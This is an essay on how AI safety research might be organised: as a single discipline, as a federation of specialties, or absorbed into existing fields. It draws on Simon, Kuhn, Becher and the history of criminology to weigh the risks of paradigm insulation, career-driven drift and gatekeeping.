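Simon's account suits AI safety in some ways, because a licensing rule and a method of supervising a language model are both designs. He described an artefact as a meeting point between its inner environment (what it consists of and how it is organised) and the outer environment in which it has to work. A sundial is a good clock in a sunny country, but a navigator needs a clock that keeps time on a rolling ship. In the same way, an engineer can ask whether a vision system works in fog, and a lawyer can ask whether a licensing rule works when companies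 can move abroad.

The weak point in treating design as the shared subject is that little of a designer's knowledge seems to be general. An engineer who gave up bridges to draft licensing rules could still use her knowledge of decision theory, but she would have to learn almost everything else. The general part is probably enough for a good course, but not enough to referee a paper on bridges or licensing. People who design more capable AI also use the same general knowledge, so it can't distinguish AI safety from the rest of engineering.

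### What becoming a discipline could cost

Kuhn thought mature sciences needed paradigms, but he warned in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that a paradigm can "insulate the community from those socially important problems" that don't fit the form of a puzzle.

1. A paradigm gives researchers tools, along with a supply of puzzles that those tools can probably solve.
2. The researchers work on these puzzles and leave other questions to somebody else.
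3. Some questions that matter a great deal for preventing harm can't be stated in terms of the tools.
4. So researchers with a paradigm will neglect some of the questions that matter most.

An interpretability researcher might have excellent tools for finding patterns inside a model, but they don't help her ask who should be able to stop its release. Leaving a question to others is neglect only if nobody else takes it up. If lawyers are working on this one, she can reasonably continue her own research.

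Kuhn also thought this insulation had benefits. A scientist, unlike an engineer or many doctors, doesn't have to choose a problem because it urgently needs a solution, and can wait until the right tools exist. Social scientists often justify their choice of problem by its social importance, and Kuhn expected natural scientists to solve theirs faster. That is a good reason for patience in physics, but it's less comforting to someone who thinks a catastrophe could happen within ten years, since a field could solve many puzzles in that time without solving the ones that matter for preventing it.

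A related worry is that the researchers' careers will gradually replace their mission.

1. In a discipline, people advance mainly by publishing.
2. Referees agree more easily about a rigorous answer to a small question than about a rough answer to an important one.
3. So researchers drift towards small questions, and their original purpose survives mainly in the introductions to their papers.

*Scholasticism*, an essay on political science, complains that researchers achieve rigour by dividing inquiry into tiny subjects, and that their results are often trivial or unrealistic. It also reports that the American Political Science Association's 2010 conference programme had fourteen pages about awards, and that some sections struggled to find candidates for their awards. Simon described a similar change in professional schools. He said that engineering schools had become schools of physics and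 mathematics, and medical schools had become schools of biology, because universities respected subjects that were formal and easy to teach.

It isn't clear that disciplines cause this drift, since people outside them also look for work that others will reward. A company's researcher may choose a project that improves a product, and a fellow with five months may choose a benchmark because she can finish it. The drift is easier to correct when outsiders can see whether the work is succeeding. If oncologists spent decades on elegant but trivial problems, people would notice that patients weren't living any longer. Researchers trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened get no such correction, so AI safety is more prone to drift than oncology, whether or not it has its own departments.

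Critics also object to the power that disciplines give their members. Martin argues in *Tied Knowledge* that academics are so attached to disciplinary divisions partly because those divisions are tied to power in universities.

1. The members of a discipline control its posts and journals.
2. They tend to favour people who think and work as they do.
3. So people with useful but unfamiliar ideas can't contribute.

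Members of a discipline have less control over its ideas than over its jobs. Work in Progress describes disciplines that mostly hire people with credentials in the same field, yet exchange ideas and techniques easily and quickly. A statistician can change how psychologists analyse experiments without having a job in psychology. A newcomer with an unfamiliar idea and no post in any discipline will find it much harder to have that kind of influence.

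The usual reply is that fields without a discipline's institutions also have gatekeepers, who are less visible. In AI safety, mentors choose fellows, donors decide which organisations survive, and organisers decide whom to invite to a retreat. They may choose well, but an applicant may never learn why she failed, or that a successful rival had a friend on the committee. Journal editors also make mistakes, but they usually send the author the referees' reports, and she can complain or submit the paper elsewhere. The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks informal fields are open to all. It doesn't show that formal gatekeepers do less damage, since a department that appoints the wrong person may keep him for thirty years, while a donor can change her mind within a year.

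### Three ways to organise the field

AI safety researchers could try to build one discipline, with its own departments and degrees. They could instead form a federation, in which specialties such as interpretability, robustness and governance keep their own standards but share a purpose, some meetings and perhaps funding. Or existing disciplines could absorb the work, which is the option Russell's comparison with bridge building supports.

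| Arrangement | What researchers would gain | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| One discipline | Secure posts, common training and more independence from AI developers | Regular criticism from statisticians, lawyers and other outsiders |
| Federation | Referees who know each specialty, and room for new specialties | Any agreed way of comparing work in different specialties |
| Absorption | Established posts, journals and standards | A home for problems that no existing discipline wants |

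The founders of a single discipline of AI safety would soon have to decide what to teach first-year students. They could choose decision theory, machine learning, safety engineering or law, but each would suit one part of the field. If they couldn't agree, teachers would probably keep teaching the subjects they trained in. The example of criminology suggests that a department can survive without an agreed core if employers want its graduates. But Heimer, Sampson and Savelsberg thought that much would be lost if criminology separated from sociology, and AI safety would have more fields to separate from.

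In a federation, members would not have to agree on a curriculum, but the disciplines that employ them would still influence their work. Becher, who spent about a decade studying the cultures of twelve academic subjects, saw this happen at the University of Sussex. The university opened in 1961 on interdisciplinary principles, which its staff gradually modified under pressure from the disciplines. A robustness researcher who needs promotion in a computer science department will likewise tend to write for computer scientists. A federation would also need disciplines to train most of its members, which fits the argument in an essay from the Social Science Research Council in New York that disciplinary and interdisciplinary work depend on each other. Medical specialties hold together partly because every doctor first gets the same general training, and AI safety has no equivalent.

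Absorption would work best for projects that an existing discipline already wants. Inside Higher Ed reported that an American Sociological Association task force, set up to study the association's relationship with criminology, argued that students of criminal justice need a lot of sociology. Chris Uggen, a criminologist who chaired a sociology department but wasn't on the task force, took this as a sign that sociology was "worried about losing intellectual jurisdiction" over a popular area. Computer science departments might also want the popular parts of AI safety. But they might find the theorem on shutdown too remote from real systems, and philosophers might find it too technical.

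### If the danger recedes or changes

Suppose developers learned to build AI systems that people could reliably control, and the danger receded. A discipline of AI safety would still have professors, students and journals, and its members would have good reason to look for another danger. The American charity that had paid for much of the research on polio made a similar change in 1958, turning to birth defects a few years after the first vaccine. Its staff and donors found a new use for a good organisation, but AI safety professors who feared for their posts might be tempted to exaggerate whatever danger remained. But the discipline would also still have people who understood the old danger if it came back.

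A federation would be easier to wind down. Specialists with their own subjects would carry on studying them, but would have less reason to meet. Donors would save money, but would find it hard to reassemble the group if they turned out to be wrong about the danger. Under absorption there would be little to wind down. Statisticians would audit something else, and any general knowledge they had gained would stay in their textbooks.

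The danger might also change. Developers could replace neural networks with a different technology, or the main worry could shift from systems that disobey people to governments that misuse obedient ones. A discipline whose professors had all studied neural networks would probably adapt slowly, and the insulation Kuhn described would do the most harm in this case. A federation could recruit political scientists and let another specialty shrink if its members agreed that the new danger was part of their purpose, but the disputes over bias and extinction suggest they might not. If existing disciplines had absorbed the field, some political scientists might already be studying the misuse of obedient systems without being recruited, but nobody would have the job of watching for dangers that no discipline covered.
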